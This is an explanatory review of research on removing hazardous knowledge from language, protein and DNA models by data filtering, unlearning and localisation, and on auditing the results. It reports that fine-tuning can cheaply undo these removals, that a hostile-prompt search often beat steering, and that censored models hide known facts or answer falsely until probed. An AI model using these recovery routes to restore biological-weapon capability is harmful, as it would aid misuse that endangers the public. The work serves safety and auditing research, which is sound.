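Li, Chen and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether filtering out toxic text makes toxicity harder to control later. A network has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so some concepts share directions in its activations. They suspected that a concept the model rarely sees gets a direction that overlaps heavily with those of unrelated concepts, so pushing against that direction would disturb those concepts too.

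In a toy network with four dimensions and twelve features, the tangling of a rare feature dropped sharply as researchers added more examples of it. The researchers then trained versions of Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an online forum known for abuse, which made up between 0% and 25% of the total.

The table compares the model trained on clean text with the one trained on 10% toxic text, which gave the best results. "Steering" means pushing the activations away from toxicity while the model writes, and "preference training" means fine-tuning on pairs of better and worse answers. Lower is better in every column.

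| Treatment | ToxiGen, clean | ToxiGen, 10% toxic | RealToxicityPrompts, clean | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% toxic | Prediction error, clean | Prediction error, 10% toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Polite instructions | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
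| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

The model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model before treatment, but less toxic after any of the treatments. Some of its advantage under steering disappears when we compare rows with similar prediction error. Medium steering of the 4chan model and strong steering of the clean one result in similar errors (2.85 and 2.88) and similar scores on RealToxicityPrompts, though the 4chan model is still much less toxic on ToxiGen. Preference training gives the clearest result, with large improvements on both tests and almost no extra error.

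Beyond 10% toxic text, toxicity after steering began to rise again. Even with strong steering, an automated search for hostile prompts succeeded against the toxic model 38.5% of the time, compared with 46% for the clean one.

#### From toxicity to technical knowledge

Li, Chen and colleagues leave other kinds of data to future work, and there are good reasons to doubt that their result extends to virology. A developer wants a model to recognise insults but not produce them. The model trained on 4chan was better at recognising toxic text. This ability is harmless, and it may be why the model was easier to steer. In virology, a better understanding of the subject is itself the hazard. Steering leaves that understanding in place, and a user with the weights can turn the steering off.

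The Olmo-7B experiments that Ai2 describes also suggest the opposite, since facts that appeared more often in training were harder to erase. More training text on a topic may make it easier to steer a model away from the topic as a whole but harder to delete specific facts about it. The cleaner separation from other concepts is the only part of the toxicity result that could carry over. If more virology text gave virology its own directions in the network, a developer might be able to remove it with less damage to the rest of biology. Testing this would require training models on varying amounts of virology text, then using the same methods to remove the virology knowledge from each and try to recover it.

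### What excision costs

Removing hazardous knowledge after training means that a model with the full capability exists, at least for a while. Someone who steals the weights before the unlearning or deletion gets that capability. A developer who wants to sell versions with and without the hazardous knowledge has to keep the full model permanently. With the modules of Roland and colleagues, changing a single number from zero to one completely restores the model's knowledge of the subject, which is as easy for a thief as for a vetted laboratory. For an open-weight release, the developer can delete the modules first. Filtering avoids the risk of theft only if the developer never trains an unfiltered version for trusted users.

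Cloud and colleagues report that their results depend heavily on which text they confine, where they confine it and how strictly, which makes it hard to balance removing hazardous material against keeping the model's general ability. Anthropic, whose researchers worked on the modules with Roland and colleagues, calls those results preliminary and is "not sure" it will ever use the method in a product.

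The hardest problem is that hazardous and ordinary knowledge overlap. In the experiments on Zephyr-7B, unlearning barely lowered the score on college biology but greatly reduced the score on introductory virology, which any medical student needs. Li, Pan and colleagues used general Wikipedia text as the material to preserve, because text closer to the subject risked teaching the model the hazardous knowledge again. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) attributes such damage to RMU disturbing all features alike, including those that both kinds of knowledge share, and proposes disturbing only selected ones.

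The same overlap limits localisation. Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 700 million parameters, confining what it learned from 20 common virology words, such as "virus", "DNA" and "cell", to marked neurons. Deleting those neurons raised the prediction error by 1.69 on hazardous biology and by 1.94 on ordinary educational text. A short round of training on ordinary text repaired most of the general damage. After that repair and a little retraining on two hazardous documents, the error was still 0.18 higher on hazardous biology and 0.03 higher on ordinary text. The deletion therefore removed something specific to biology, but far less than the first figures suggested.

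Cloud and colleagues argue that the overlap between hazardous and useful knowledge is a reason to prefer localisation to filtering. Like Wei, they expect that a filter broad enough to work could make the model useless for biology, but they think localisation might isolate a narrower set of abilities. They accept that some loss may be unavoidable with any method, because deleting knowledge that two capabilities depend on affects both.

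## Which is harder to undo by further training?

Unlearning after training is usually the easiest to undo. Undoing filtering or localisation takes more training, in some comparisons more than ten times as much. A newer method that trains the model against the removed documents takes the most training to undo. But none of them costs much to undo for someone who has the removed data. The highest cost researchers have calculated is about $80 of computing.

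The amount of training needed to restore a capability is also evidence of how much knowledge a model retains. If unlearning has only stopped a model from using its knowledge, a little training should make that knowledge usable again. A model that lacks the knowledge has to learn it, which should take closer to the amount of text the unfiltered model learned it from. Substitution would put the amount somewhere in between, because a filtered model that had rebuilt part of its virology from general biology would have less left to learn.

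### What the speed of relearning shows

Inferring that removed knowledge survived in a model because further training brings it back is safest when that training has nothing to do with the removed subject, since unrelated data can't teach it. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) sets out the right comparison, which is a model retrained from scratch without the unwanted data and then given the same harmless training. *From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison with image classifiers. After unlearning, the classifiers got about half of the removed images right. Fine-tuning them on only the remaining images could raise this to nearly 100%, while classifiers that had never seen the removed images stayed at 50%. The information must therefore have survived in the weights of the unlearned classifiers.

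*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) found similar recovery in networks simple enough for researchers to identify what each had learned. As an erased concept came back, the weights consistently moved parallel to their path during erasure, which random drift would not explain.

Slow relearning is harder to interpret. Deeb and Roger point out that there is no reliable baseline for how many steps count as slow, and that some methods make fine-tuning harder without removing anything. A textbook result about gradient descent, the basic training algorithm, shows how this can happen. If the error is a smooth, bowl-shaped function of the weights, the number of steps needed to shrink the distance from the lowest possible error from *G* to *ε* is at most:

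*κ* · ln(*G* / *ε*)

The condition number *κ* is the ratio of the bowl's steepest curvature to its gentlest. With *κ* = 10, shrinking the distance from 1 to 0.01 takes at most 46 steps. Doubling the starting distance adds only 7 steps to this limit, but doubling *κ* raises it to 92. A treatment could therefore make relearning much slower by changing the shape of the bowl, even if the model knows as much as before. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) derives a limit on relearning time from the same two quantities. Real networks don't have bowl-shaped errors, but they too can be hard to train for reasons unrelated to what they know.

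Test scores can also exaggerate recovery. In *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, fine-tuning on school mathematics problems raised WMDP scores for five of six unlearned models. But only 40% to 47% of the recovered answers looked genuine, and the others contained contradictory reasoning or garbled text.

### Filtering compared with unlearning and localisation

O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their 6.9-billion-parameter models on scientific documents about the hazardous subject, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. They report that the filtered models resisted this training throughout, more than ten times as long as models treated with circuit breaking and similar methods. Earlier defences had usually failed within several hundred steps. Maiwald and colleagues interpret the result less favourably, as showing that the lost performance did return, after up to 10,000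 steps.

O'Brien and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia articles. The filtered models' scores on hazardous biology did not change. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, so the models treated with it evidently still had the knowledge. The filtered models either lacked it or held it in a form that this training could not bring out.

Filtering had a smaller advantage in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned models on medical journal articles until they predicted these as well as a model trained on unfiltered data. At 1.8 billion parameters, undoing document filtering took 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a model's activations. Undoing token filtering took 3 times as many tokens as undoing RMU when the medical words stayed in the input, and 13 times as many when placeholders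 replaced them. The paper's headline figure of about ten times applies only to this last, strictest kind of filtering.

*Beyond Data Filtering* includes localisation in the comparison. The researchers removed biology from 254-million-parameter models trained on Wikipedia, then fine-tuned them on equal amounts of biology and other text. The table shows how much biology each model needed to match the unfiltered model. The last column compares this with the roughly 137 million tokens of biology in the unfiltered model's pretraining data.

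| Method | Biology tokens needed | Share of the original biology |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning (RMU) | 13 million | 10% |
| Weak filter (biology articles only) | 85 million | 62% |
| Strict filter (neighbouring subjects too) | 92 million | 67% |
| Localisation, then deletion | 92 million | 67% |

The unlearned model recovered the subject with little further training, while the filtered models had to relearn much of it. Localisation was as hard to undo as strict filtering, even though the model had trained on all the biology before the deletion. So removal can be hard to undo even when a model has already learned the subject.

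Localisation's resistance to further training may come partly from general damage, since the localised model was also slightly worse at everything else. To check, the researchers fine-tuned filtered models whose training they had stopped early, so that their general ability matched the localised model's. In the later stages of fine-tuning, the localised model learned biology at about the same rate as the model with the weak filter.

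### Training against the removed documents

The documents that a filter removes show exactly what the model should be bad at predicting. Glarou and Jaggi use them for this purpose in their method, DETER. They tested it on medicine, as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject, in three steps:

1. Rank the documents by medical content, and remove the highest-ranked until they make up 20% of the corpus.
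2. Pretrain the model on the rest in the usual way.
3. After every 50 training steps, take one step on the most medical of the removed documents with the direction of learning reversed, so that the model gets *worse* at predicting them.

Unlike a filtered model, this model sees some of the documents that filtering would remove, but training never rewards it for predicting them. It also never knows the whole subject at any point in training, as a model does before excision. The closest parallel among the discrimination cases is the credit score that the FTC built by penalising variables for predicting race.

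The next table shows how much medical text, in millions of tokens, each model needed in further training to predict medical articles as well as a model of the same size trained on unfiltered data. Here Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to a model that they had already trained on filtered data.

| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
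| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

DETER's advantage over document filtering grew from 3-fold to 20-fold, with little damage to the model's general ability. But Glarou and Jaggi pretrained each model only once, and they changed the settings for DETER and token filtering for the largest model. Even 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01% of the largest model's pretraining tokens.

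These experiments also show that performance before fine-tuning poorly predicts how much text a model needs to recover. At the largest size, the model treated with RMU did worse on medical questions than the DETER model but needed only a fourteenth as much text to recover. Training algorithms keep running averages of recent changes to the weights, and DETER keeps separate averages for ordinary and reversed steps. When Glarou and Jaggi combined these averages in their smallest model, the method appeared far more effective, raising the error on medical articles by 10.99 instead of 0.47. But recovery took about the same amount of text, because nearly all the extra error disappeared within the first few steps of fine-tuning.

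It isn't clear why DETER works. The reversed steps may remove medical knowledge that the model picks up from the remaining text. If so, filtered models relearn medicine quickly partly because they already have substitutes for it, and DETER removes those substitutes. The reversed steps may instead leave the weights in a state from which medicine is harder to learn, like a higher *κ* in the formula. The damage spread to medical text and questions beyond the documents used for the reversed steps, which fits both explanations. Glarou and Jaggi suggest examining the models' internal representations to find out.

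DETER's advantage is also smaller on some measures. After the longest fine-tuning runs, the DETER and token-filtered models did about equally well on medical questions, though both still did worse than the document-filtered model.

### Protein and DNA models

Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered protein models on the viral sequences they had removed. The 3-billion-parameter model took 12 to 20 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip, to match the unfiltered model's predictions of viral proteins. That much computing would cost $47 to $79. The range is wide because they tested the model only at intervals. At the same rates, fine-tuning it to predict the effects of mutations as well as the unfiltered model would cost about $16 to $24.

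The recovery was thorough. When Maiwald and colleagues gave the recovered and unfiltered models the same extra training on laboratory measurements, the two performed almost equally well on viral proteins.

The cost rose with model size, from roughly $1 at 150 million parameters to $15 at 650 million. Larger models learned more from each fine-tuning step, but filtering had put them further behind. They also use more computation per token. That alone could explain the increase between 650 million and 3 billion parameters, since computation per token rose about fourfold and the total cost rose three- to sixfold.

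At 650 million parameters, recovering performance on listed pathogens took less than half as much computing as recovering it on a group of unclassified viruses and viruses that infect bacteria. The average amount of computing required, like the average loss, therefore overstates the protection against the most dangerous viruses.

Harmless fine-tuning helped the protein models, though it had not helped O'Brien and colleagues' language models. Maiwald and colleagues trained the largest filtered model on measurements of mutations in *non-viral* proteins only. Its average score for viral mutations rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of the gap with the original unfiltered model. On a separate set of viral tests, the training closed 33% of the gap. The unfiltered model also improved with this training and remained ahead, so some of the gain was probably a general improvement at the task. Still,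 training on permitted data alone was evidently enough for the filtered model to predict more about viruses than its first scores suggested.

Evidence from DNA models is weaker. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025, *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 on the kind of genomes its developers had left out of its training data. Its predictions for 12 other viruses improved slightly, but not significantly more than those of a version fine-tuned on viruses that infect bacteria. The model fine-tuned on the excluded kind of genomes scored 0.59 on a test of predicting which mutations help a virus evade antibodies, up from chance level (0.5) before fine-tuning. A specialised tool scored 0.8.

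Nobody has trained an unfiltered Evo 2, so we can't tell how much of the lost ability came back. If an unfiltered version would also score 0.59, fine-tuning undid the filter completely, but if it would score 0.8, most of the protection survived. Black and colleagues also had to shorten the stretch of DNA the model could read at once, which may have made it worse at everything.

*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* reports that DNA models can quickly recover excluded knowledge in some cases, such as when they generalise from one species to another in the same genus. This is consistent with the weak transfer between virus families in the protein models, because species in the same genus are much more closely related than viruses from different families.

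### Why the costs differ so much

The amount of text needed to undo filtering varies enormously between studies, even as a share of what each model read in pretraining.

| Subject removed | Parameters | Test of recovery | Tokens used in fine-tuning | Share of pretraining tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 1.03 billion | Predicting journal articles | 0.10 million | 0.0005% |
| Biology relevant to weapons | 6.9 billion | Answering questions | 305 million, with resistance reported throughout | 0.06% |
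| Viral proteins | 3 billion | Predicting viral proteins | Up to 1.4 billion | 0.4% |
| Biology on Wikipedia (weak filter) | 254 million | Predicting Wikipedia articles | 85 million | 2.3% |

The first figure, a hundred thousand tokens, is about the length of a novel, which is too little text for the model to have learned medicine from scratch. One likely reason it is so low is that fine-tuning on journal articles teaches their style and format as well as medicine. The unfiltered model that set the target had learned from educational web pages, not specifically from journal articles, so a filtered model could reach the target partly by learning the style. The Wikipedia models had already learned the style of the test articles, and they needed 850 times as much text.

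Answering questions requires particular facts, which a model may not learn from documents that lower its average prediction error. A filtered model might therefore predict medical text as well as an unfiltered one long before it can answer the same questions.

Durability also depends on how broad the removed subject is. Rathi and Radford's document filter left medical words in most of the corpus, so their filtered models already knew a good deal of medicine. O'Brien and colleagues removed a much narrower subject more thoroughly. These differences could explain why document filtering was more than ten times as durable as excision in O'Brien and colleagues' experiments but only 1.5 times as durable in Rathi and Radford's.

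The studies also seem to disagree about model size. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed a smaller share of their pretraining computation to recover, while Maiwald and colleagues found that they needed a larger share of their pretraining tokens. This is partly because Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount of pretraining data, while Rathi and Radford gave larger models more. Glarou and Jaggi also gave larger models more data, and their results show how much this matters. Undoing document filtering took 0.13 million tokens for their smallest model and 0.10 million for their largest, but the share of pretraining this represented fell by a factor of about 12.

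None of these figures includes the cost of obtaining the removed data. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of O'Brien and colleagues' fine-tuning runs would cost about $50 in computing. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to run a hundred steps could easily run thousands more, and think getting good data is the more likely obstacle. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, even though they contain only fairly harmless material. A dangerous collection might require scarcer expertise. But nobody knows how good the data has to be for fine-tuning to work.

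For proteins, most of the relevant sequences are already in public databases, so getting the data to retrain a filtered model is hardly an obstacle. Maiwald and colleagues suggest controlling access to the data or to the models. They are hopeful about data controls because transfer between virus families is weak.

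## When does filtering hide a capability from an audit?

Filtering can hide a capability when an audit scores only a model's direct answers. The best evidence comes from a DNA model trained without the genomes of viruses that infect humans. Researchers could predict the effects of viral mutations much better from the model's activations than from its outputs. However, the model's general knowledge of biology and the researchers' own labelled examples probably explain much of the difference. Researchers have also tried to elicit hidden knowledge from filtered language models, but have found little.

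### Four states behind the same low score

Suppose a filtered model scores near chance on questions about virology. It could be in any of four states:

- **Absent.** The model doesn't have the knowledge and would have to learn it.
- **Readable in the activations.** The model's internal signals separate right answers from wrong ones, but its answers do not.
- **Recoverable by modest training.** The knowledge appears after further training that was too brief, or too unrelated, to have taught it.
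- **Available with tools.** The model fails from memory but succeeds when it can search or read documents.

A plain question-and-answer test can give the same result in every case. The table lists the tests that tell the states apart.

| State | Test | Comparison the auditor needs | What can mislead the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Further training on the removed documents, once the other tests have found nothing | A model that never saw the subject | Some treatments slow learning without removing knowledge |
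| Readable in the activations | A probe trained to read answers from the activations | The same probe on an unfiltered model, and on one that certainly lacks the knowledge | The probe may learn the task from its own training examples |
| Recoverable by modest training | Fine-tuning on unrelated text, or on some of the removed facts before testing the others | An unfiltered model given the same training | The model may just get better at the test |
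| Available with tools | The same questions with and without search or the relevant papers | A person with the same papers | Easy questions test only reading |

The states can overlap. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models seemed to lack the knowledge, but they did well when the prompt contained the relevant abstract.

*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) inadvertently illustrates why an auditor can't stop after one negative result. The method adapts a forensic test in which an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible false ones and looks for a stronger reaction to the true one. Dingeto takes multiple-choice questions that a model answers correctly and computes the average difference between its activations for right and wrong options. On a new question, Dingeto treats the option whose activations lie furthest in that direction as the one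 the model recognises.

When eight models were prompted to hide what they knew, this method identified the right option 70% to 87% of the time. On questions the models did not know, it was right 28% to 40% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. After unlearning, recognition of the unlearned material fell to the same level as for questions the model had never known.

Dingeto calls this erasure because no prompt brings the knowledge back, but accepts that light fine-tuning can restore some of it. Deeb and Roger restored most of the knowledge that similar unlearning methods had seemed to remove. A model can therefore fail to answer the questions correctly, show no sign of the knowledge in this test of its activations, and still have it in its weights.

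In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI evaluated gpt-oss before and after training meant to maximise its biological abilities, and also considered web browsing. Across four external tests, gpt-oss did about as well as OpenAI's earlier model o3. OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with released models such as DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2. These comparisons help to show whether releasing gpt-oss added to the existing danger, but not what its data filter had achieved.

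### What probes found in a filtered DNA model

The most direct evidence for concealment comes from *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, in which Boyi Wei and colleagues at Scale AI, Princeton University and other institutions tested the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2. (Boyi Wei is not Jerry Wei, who criticised filtering at Anthropic.)

In one test, Evo 2 ranked mutations in human viruses by their effect. The score was the absolute correlation between its ranking and laboratory measurements, from 0 to 1. The usual method, which ranks mutated sequences by the probability the model assigns to them, scored an average of only 0.034. Earlier work had taken this result as a sign that Evo 2 had learned little about such mutations.

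The researchers then trained a linear probe on the model's activations. From each of 14 sets of measurements, they used 400 mutations to train the probe and 100 to choose the best layer. The probe scored 0.159 on the remaining 148,505 mutations, without any change to the model's weights. Fine-tuning Evo 2 on viral genomes for about 29 hours on an H100 chip raised its output score to 0.164. The output scores come from a slightly larger set of mutations, but the outputs also did badly on the probe's test set.

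In a second test, the researchers predicted how deadly strains of influenza A are to mice, measured by the dose that kills half of them. They trained a probe on 37 examples and tested it on 332 others. In the best layer, its predictions had a correlation of 0.46 with the real doses. Fine-tuning Evo 2 on influenza sequences improved the correlation by only 5%.

An audit that checked only Evo 2's outputs would have missed both results. Wei, Siegel and Henderson conclude in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* that the dangerous knowledge "was never truly gone". They also caution that a correlation of around 0.2 for mutations is far too low for reliable misuse. A correlation of 0.159 accounts for about 2.5% of the variation in the rankings, and one of 0.46 accounts for about 21% of the variation in lethal doses.

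### Hidden knowledge or general biology?

The baselines determine how much the probes can show about the filter. The researchers had no unfiltered Evo 2, so they compared it with ESM2-650M, a protein model whose training data included viruses. The probe on Evo 2 did about as well as ESM2-650M's ordinary outputs, which suggested that filtering had made little difference to what Evo 2 learned.

But the comparison favoured Evo 2. Evo 2's probe had learned from 5,600 labelled viral mutations, whereas ESM-2 had no labelled examples. A probe on ESM-2 might have scored higher. ESM-2 is also less than a tenth of Evo 2's size and reads proteins instead of DNA. Maiwald and colleagues note that ESM-2 models are relatively poor at predicting the effects of viral mutations, so ESM-2 is a weak baseline.

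The researchers also ran their probes on Llama 3.1 8B, a language model that was not trained on DNA sequences. Evo 2 scored 53% higher on mutations and 77% higher on virulence, which implies that Llama scored about 0.10 and 0.26, or about two-thirds of Evo 2's score on mutations and more than half on virulence. Apparently, a probe can reach these scores even if the model was not trained on virology or DNA, because the probe can learn from the labelled examples and simple patterns in the sequences.

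Another weakness of the virulence test is that its probe might learn from 37 examples only which groups of related influenza strains are deadlier. The paper answers a similar objection by pointing out that the probe predicts a continuous dose from whole genomes. But predicting each group's average dose for every strain in it would still produce a correlation with the actual doses.

Evo 2's advantage over Llama could come from general knowledge of DNA, such as how genes code for proteins, or from viral sequences that the filter missed. Fine-tuning on viral genomes greatly improved the predictions from Evo 2's outputs but hardly affected the probe's. The paper concludes that the activations already contained the relevant knowledge. The probe may instead rely on general features of DNA, which more viral data would not improve. If the same probe scored much higher on an unfiltered Evo 2, that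 would mean the filter had removed something important. An equal score would mean that the probe didn't depend on viral training data.

Maiwald and colleagues' protein models allow this kind of comparison because they come in matched filtered and unfiltered pairs. They used a probe to predict which parts of a protein touch each other from each model's attention weights, which govern how the model combines information from different positions. Filtering only slightly reduced the probe's precision on viral proteins. Viral proteins fold much as other proteins do, so a probe can do well on a filtered model even if the model has no hidden knowledge of viruses.

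Their fine-tuning on *non-viral* mutations gives a rough idea of how much a filtered model's first score understates its ability. It raised the scores of both the largest filtered model and the unfiltered model on viral mutations, and narrowed the gap between them from about 0.116 to 0.091. Only about a fifth of the filter's apparent effect disappeared, so most of it seems to have been a real loss of capability.

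Rapid recovery during fine-tuning isn't good evidence of hidden knowledge if the fine-tuning data could have taught the model the capability. Boyi Wei's team fine-tuned Evo 2 on a genus of papillomaviruses with one species left out. Within 50 steps, which took less than an hour on one H100, the model predicted the missing species about as well as harmless DNA of a kind it had seen in pretraining. The team got the same result with a genus of herpesviruses. In both cases, the model could have learned what it needed from the missing species' close relatives. When the team left out a whole genus instead, 1,000 steps reduced a standard measure of the model's uncertainty by only about 20% in one virus family, and 2,000 steps made no significant difference in the other.

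### Models trained to withhold what they know

Concealment is easier to show when a model has been taught to hide something it learned. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) studies open-weight Chinese models that often refuse questions about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests or answer them falsely. The models sometimes answer truthfully, so they evidently know at least some of the facts.

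The researchers wrote 90 test questions and compiled over 1,500 relevant facts from an uncensored model's answers, which another model checked. They put each question to the censored models ten times. A fact counted as recovered if the ten answers stated it correctly more often than they contradicted it.

One model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, revealed 26% of the facts at first and 73% after fine-tuning on examples of honesty about unrelated subjects. Because those examples did not mention the censored subjects, the additional facts must have come from what the model already knew. Fine-tuning on ordinary chat data also helped, which suggests that the censorship was easy to disrupt. No method eliminated false answers. The test also doesn't show whether the model was still hiding the other 27% of the facts or had never learned them.

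Several methods made the models more honest without any training, including putting 16 truthful answers to other questions in the prompt and presenting the question as text to continue instead of as a chat. These two also worked on much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1. The censored models could also identify their own false answers almost as well as an uncensored model could, provided the researchers presented the answers as another model's work.

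These methods can't recover a fact a model never learned. An auditor of a thoroughly filtered model can still look for documents the filter missed, facts the model worked out from permitted text, and general skills that would help a misuser. The auditor can also measure how quickly the model learns the subject.

O'Brien and colleagues tried the closest equivalent on filtered language models. They searched for changes to the activations at five layers that would make a model answer 32 practice questions correctly, then applied the same changes while it answered other questions. This was surprisingly effective when the prompt listed the answer options, but failed when the model had to evaluate each answer separately. They suspect that the changes improved the model's guessing without bringing out any knowledge of biology. This fits their finding that fine-tuning on Wikipedia didn't help the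 filtered models either.

*Bergson* (2026) describes software for tracing a model's abilities to its training data and includes a test on one of the same filtered models. The researchers fine-tuned the model on 130 million tokens, mostly about the hazardous subject, and estimated how much each token had contributed to its performance on the hazardous questions. They then retrained it without the 10% of tokens that had contributed most. Its error on the questions rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed 10% at random. If fine-tuning had only unlocked existing knowledge, the choice of tokens should have mattered less. Repeating the experiment on an unlearned model would test that reasoning.

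#### What ignorance looks like inside a model

O'Brien and colleagues leave open how a model's internal workings differ when it lacks knowledge and when it is suppressing it. Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, propose a measure that compares a model's activations on questions about a subject with its activations on the same questions with identifying details removed. The differences should point in similar directions if the model has learned the subject, and in scattered directions if it hasn't.

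The measure separated questions about Harry Potter from questions about invented authors in all ten models tested. After unlearning, greater scatter was associated with less success in recovering a subject by putting examples in the prompt, but the relationship could reverse with other recovery methods.

Peleg and colleagues say the ideal test would use a model trained from scratch without the subject, but they consider this too expensive. O'Brien and colleagues have already released models very close to this ideal, with an unfiltered model for comparison. Neither Peleg and colleagues nor Dingeto used them, so it is unclear how their measures would classify a model that knows general biology but little about the part filtered out of its training data.

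### Can a filtered model still refuse?

Filtering might also make a model harder to control. A model that has never read about a danger may not recognise a request for help with it, and its activations may give a monitor nothing to detect. Models do recognise toxic text less well when they have seen less of it.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford tested this on medicine. They trained chat models with 1.8 billion parameters to refuse health questions but answer ordinary requests, then tried new questions of both kinds.

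The model trained on data with placeholders in place of medical words refused the new health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, but did not refuse ordinary requests notably more often. The model that saw the medical words in its input but did not learn to predict them refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

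Rathi and Radford suggest that refusing medical questions is easy for a token-filtered model because it only has to distinguish familiar words from unfamiliar ones. Toxic text is harder to recognise because it often uses familiar words in a different context. As evidence, they found that probes on filtered models could separate medical from other words almost as well as probes on unfiltered models, and that the difference shrank as models grew. But the filtered models were poor at separating neurology from infectious disease. A developer could therefore train such a model to refuse questions about a whole subject, but would find it hard to make it refuse only one branch. If virology were removed, the model might refuse questions about vaccines as well as weapons.

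The poor result for document filtering matters most in practice, because O'Brien and colleagues and Anthropic's researchers filtered whole documents. The result may be poor because the model learned to recognize the medical words left in the corpus but too little medicine to group them by meaning. A narrower filter might cause less trouble.

Developers can also use controls other than refusal training. O'Brien and colleagues applied circuit breaking to their filtered models, and the combination resisted prompts containing worked examples better than filtering alone. A company that hosts its model can also screen requests with a separate classifier trained on the hazardous material. Rathi and Radford add that a filtered model would need to reason at length about an unfamiliar subject, which would give a monitor more text to check. This helps only if the model is hosted and writes out its reasoning.

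### The auditor needs the removed material

As in the studies of discrimination, measuring a proxy requires data on what was removed. An auditor who has only the filtered model therefore cannot easily tell how much of the removed subject the model has replaced with proxies.

Tschantz warns of "proxy fishing", in which an auditor tries so many measures of association that a feature that isn't a proxy is bound to look like one. Someone who probes every layer of a model and reports the best result could make the same mistake. Running the same procedure on a comparison model guards against this.

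Auditors of an unlearned model can usually compare it with the version from before unlearning. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026), for example, counts information found only in the original as erased and information that both versions share as remaining. Dingeto's detector for concealed answers also needs a copy of the model from before the change. A filtered model has no earlier version that knew the subject, so its developer has to provide some other basis for comparison.

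#### Keeping the removed documents as a sealed test set

A developer could store the documents the filter removed and let approved auditors use them to test models. The auditors could measure how well a model predicts the documents, or ask it questions based on them. They could also use Deeb and Roger's design, fine-tuning the model on some of the removed facts and testing it on the others.

The sealed set would contain only documents that the filter caught. To estimate how many hazardous documents it missed, experts would also have to read a sample of what stayed in the corpus.

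The main risk of keeping a sealed collection of hazardous text is theft. Undoing a filter takes little computing, so the collection could give a thief the hardest part of an attack. O'Brien and colleagues released their models but withheld the removed documents. It would be safer to run the tests where the documents are stored and release only the scores.

#### Disclosing the filter

Describing the filter takes far less work. An auditor would want to know how the developer defined the hazardous subject, how much the filter removed, how often it erred on labelled documents and when in training the developer applied it. The section on safety filtering in the *Beam Model Technical Report* gives no amounts or error rates.

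Access to the filter would be better still, because an auditor could run known hazardous documents through it and count how many pass without seeing the developer's corpus. O'Brien and colleagues published their filtering code, so disclosure is feasible for at least some projects. But a list of key terms may draw attention to sensitive topics, and someone who knows the rules could write hazardous web pages that future filters would miss. Sharing the details only with auditors reduces these risks, though the public then has to trust the auditors. Even with a full description of the filter, an auditor wouldn't know what the model learned.

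#### Training an unfiltered comparison model

A matched unfiltered model gives the strongest evidence, and for small models it is affordable. Using the rule of thumb that training takes six operations per weight per token, and the computing prices that Maiwald and colleagues assume, a second model like those of O'Brien and colleagues would cost roughly $75,000. For a leading developer's largest model, a second run would nearly double the computation used for pretraining and create the dangerous model that filtering was supposed to avoid. A smaller pair would be cheaper and safer, but the effect of filtering changes with model size, so the results might not apply to the full model.

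Another option is to restore the missing knowledge to a copy of the filtered model. The protein models that Maiwald and colleagues restored performed almost exactly like unfiltered ones. A restored copy might therefore be a good substitute for an unfiltered model, at least for proteins. Rathi and Radford expect that a developer could put removed material back fairly efficiently.

The restored copy would be as hazardous as an unfiltered model, and making it requires the removed documents. The copy also starts from the filtered model's weights, so it may still contain any proxies that the model learned during pretraining. To find out whether filtering made a model rely more on permitted material, researchers would have to train a filtered and an unfiltered model from scratch.
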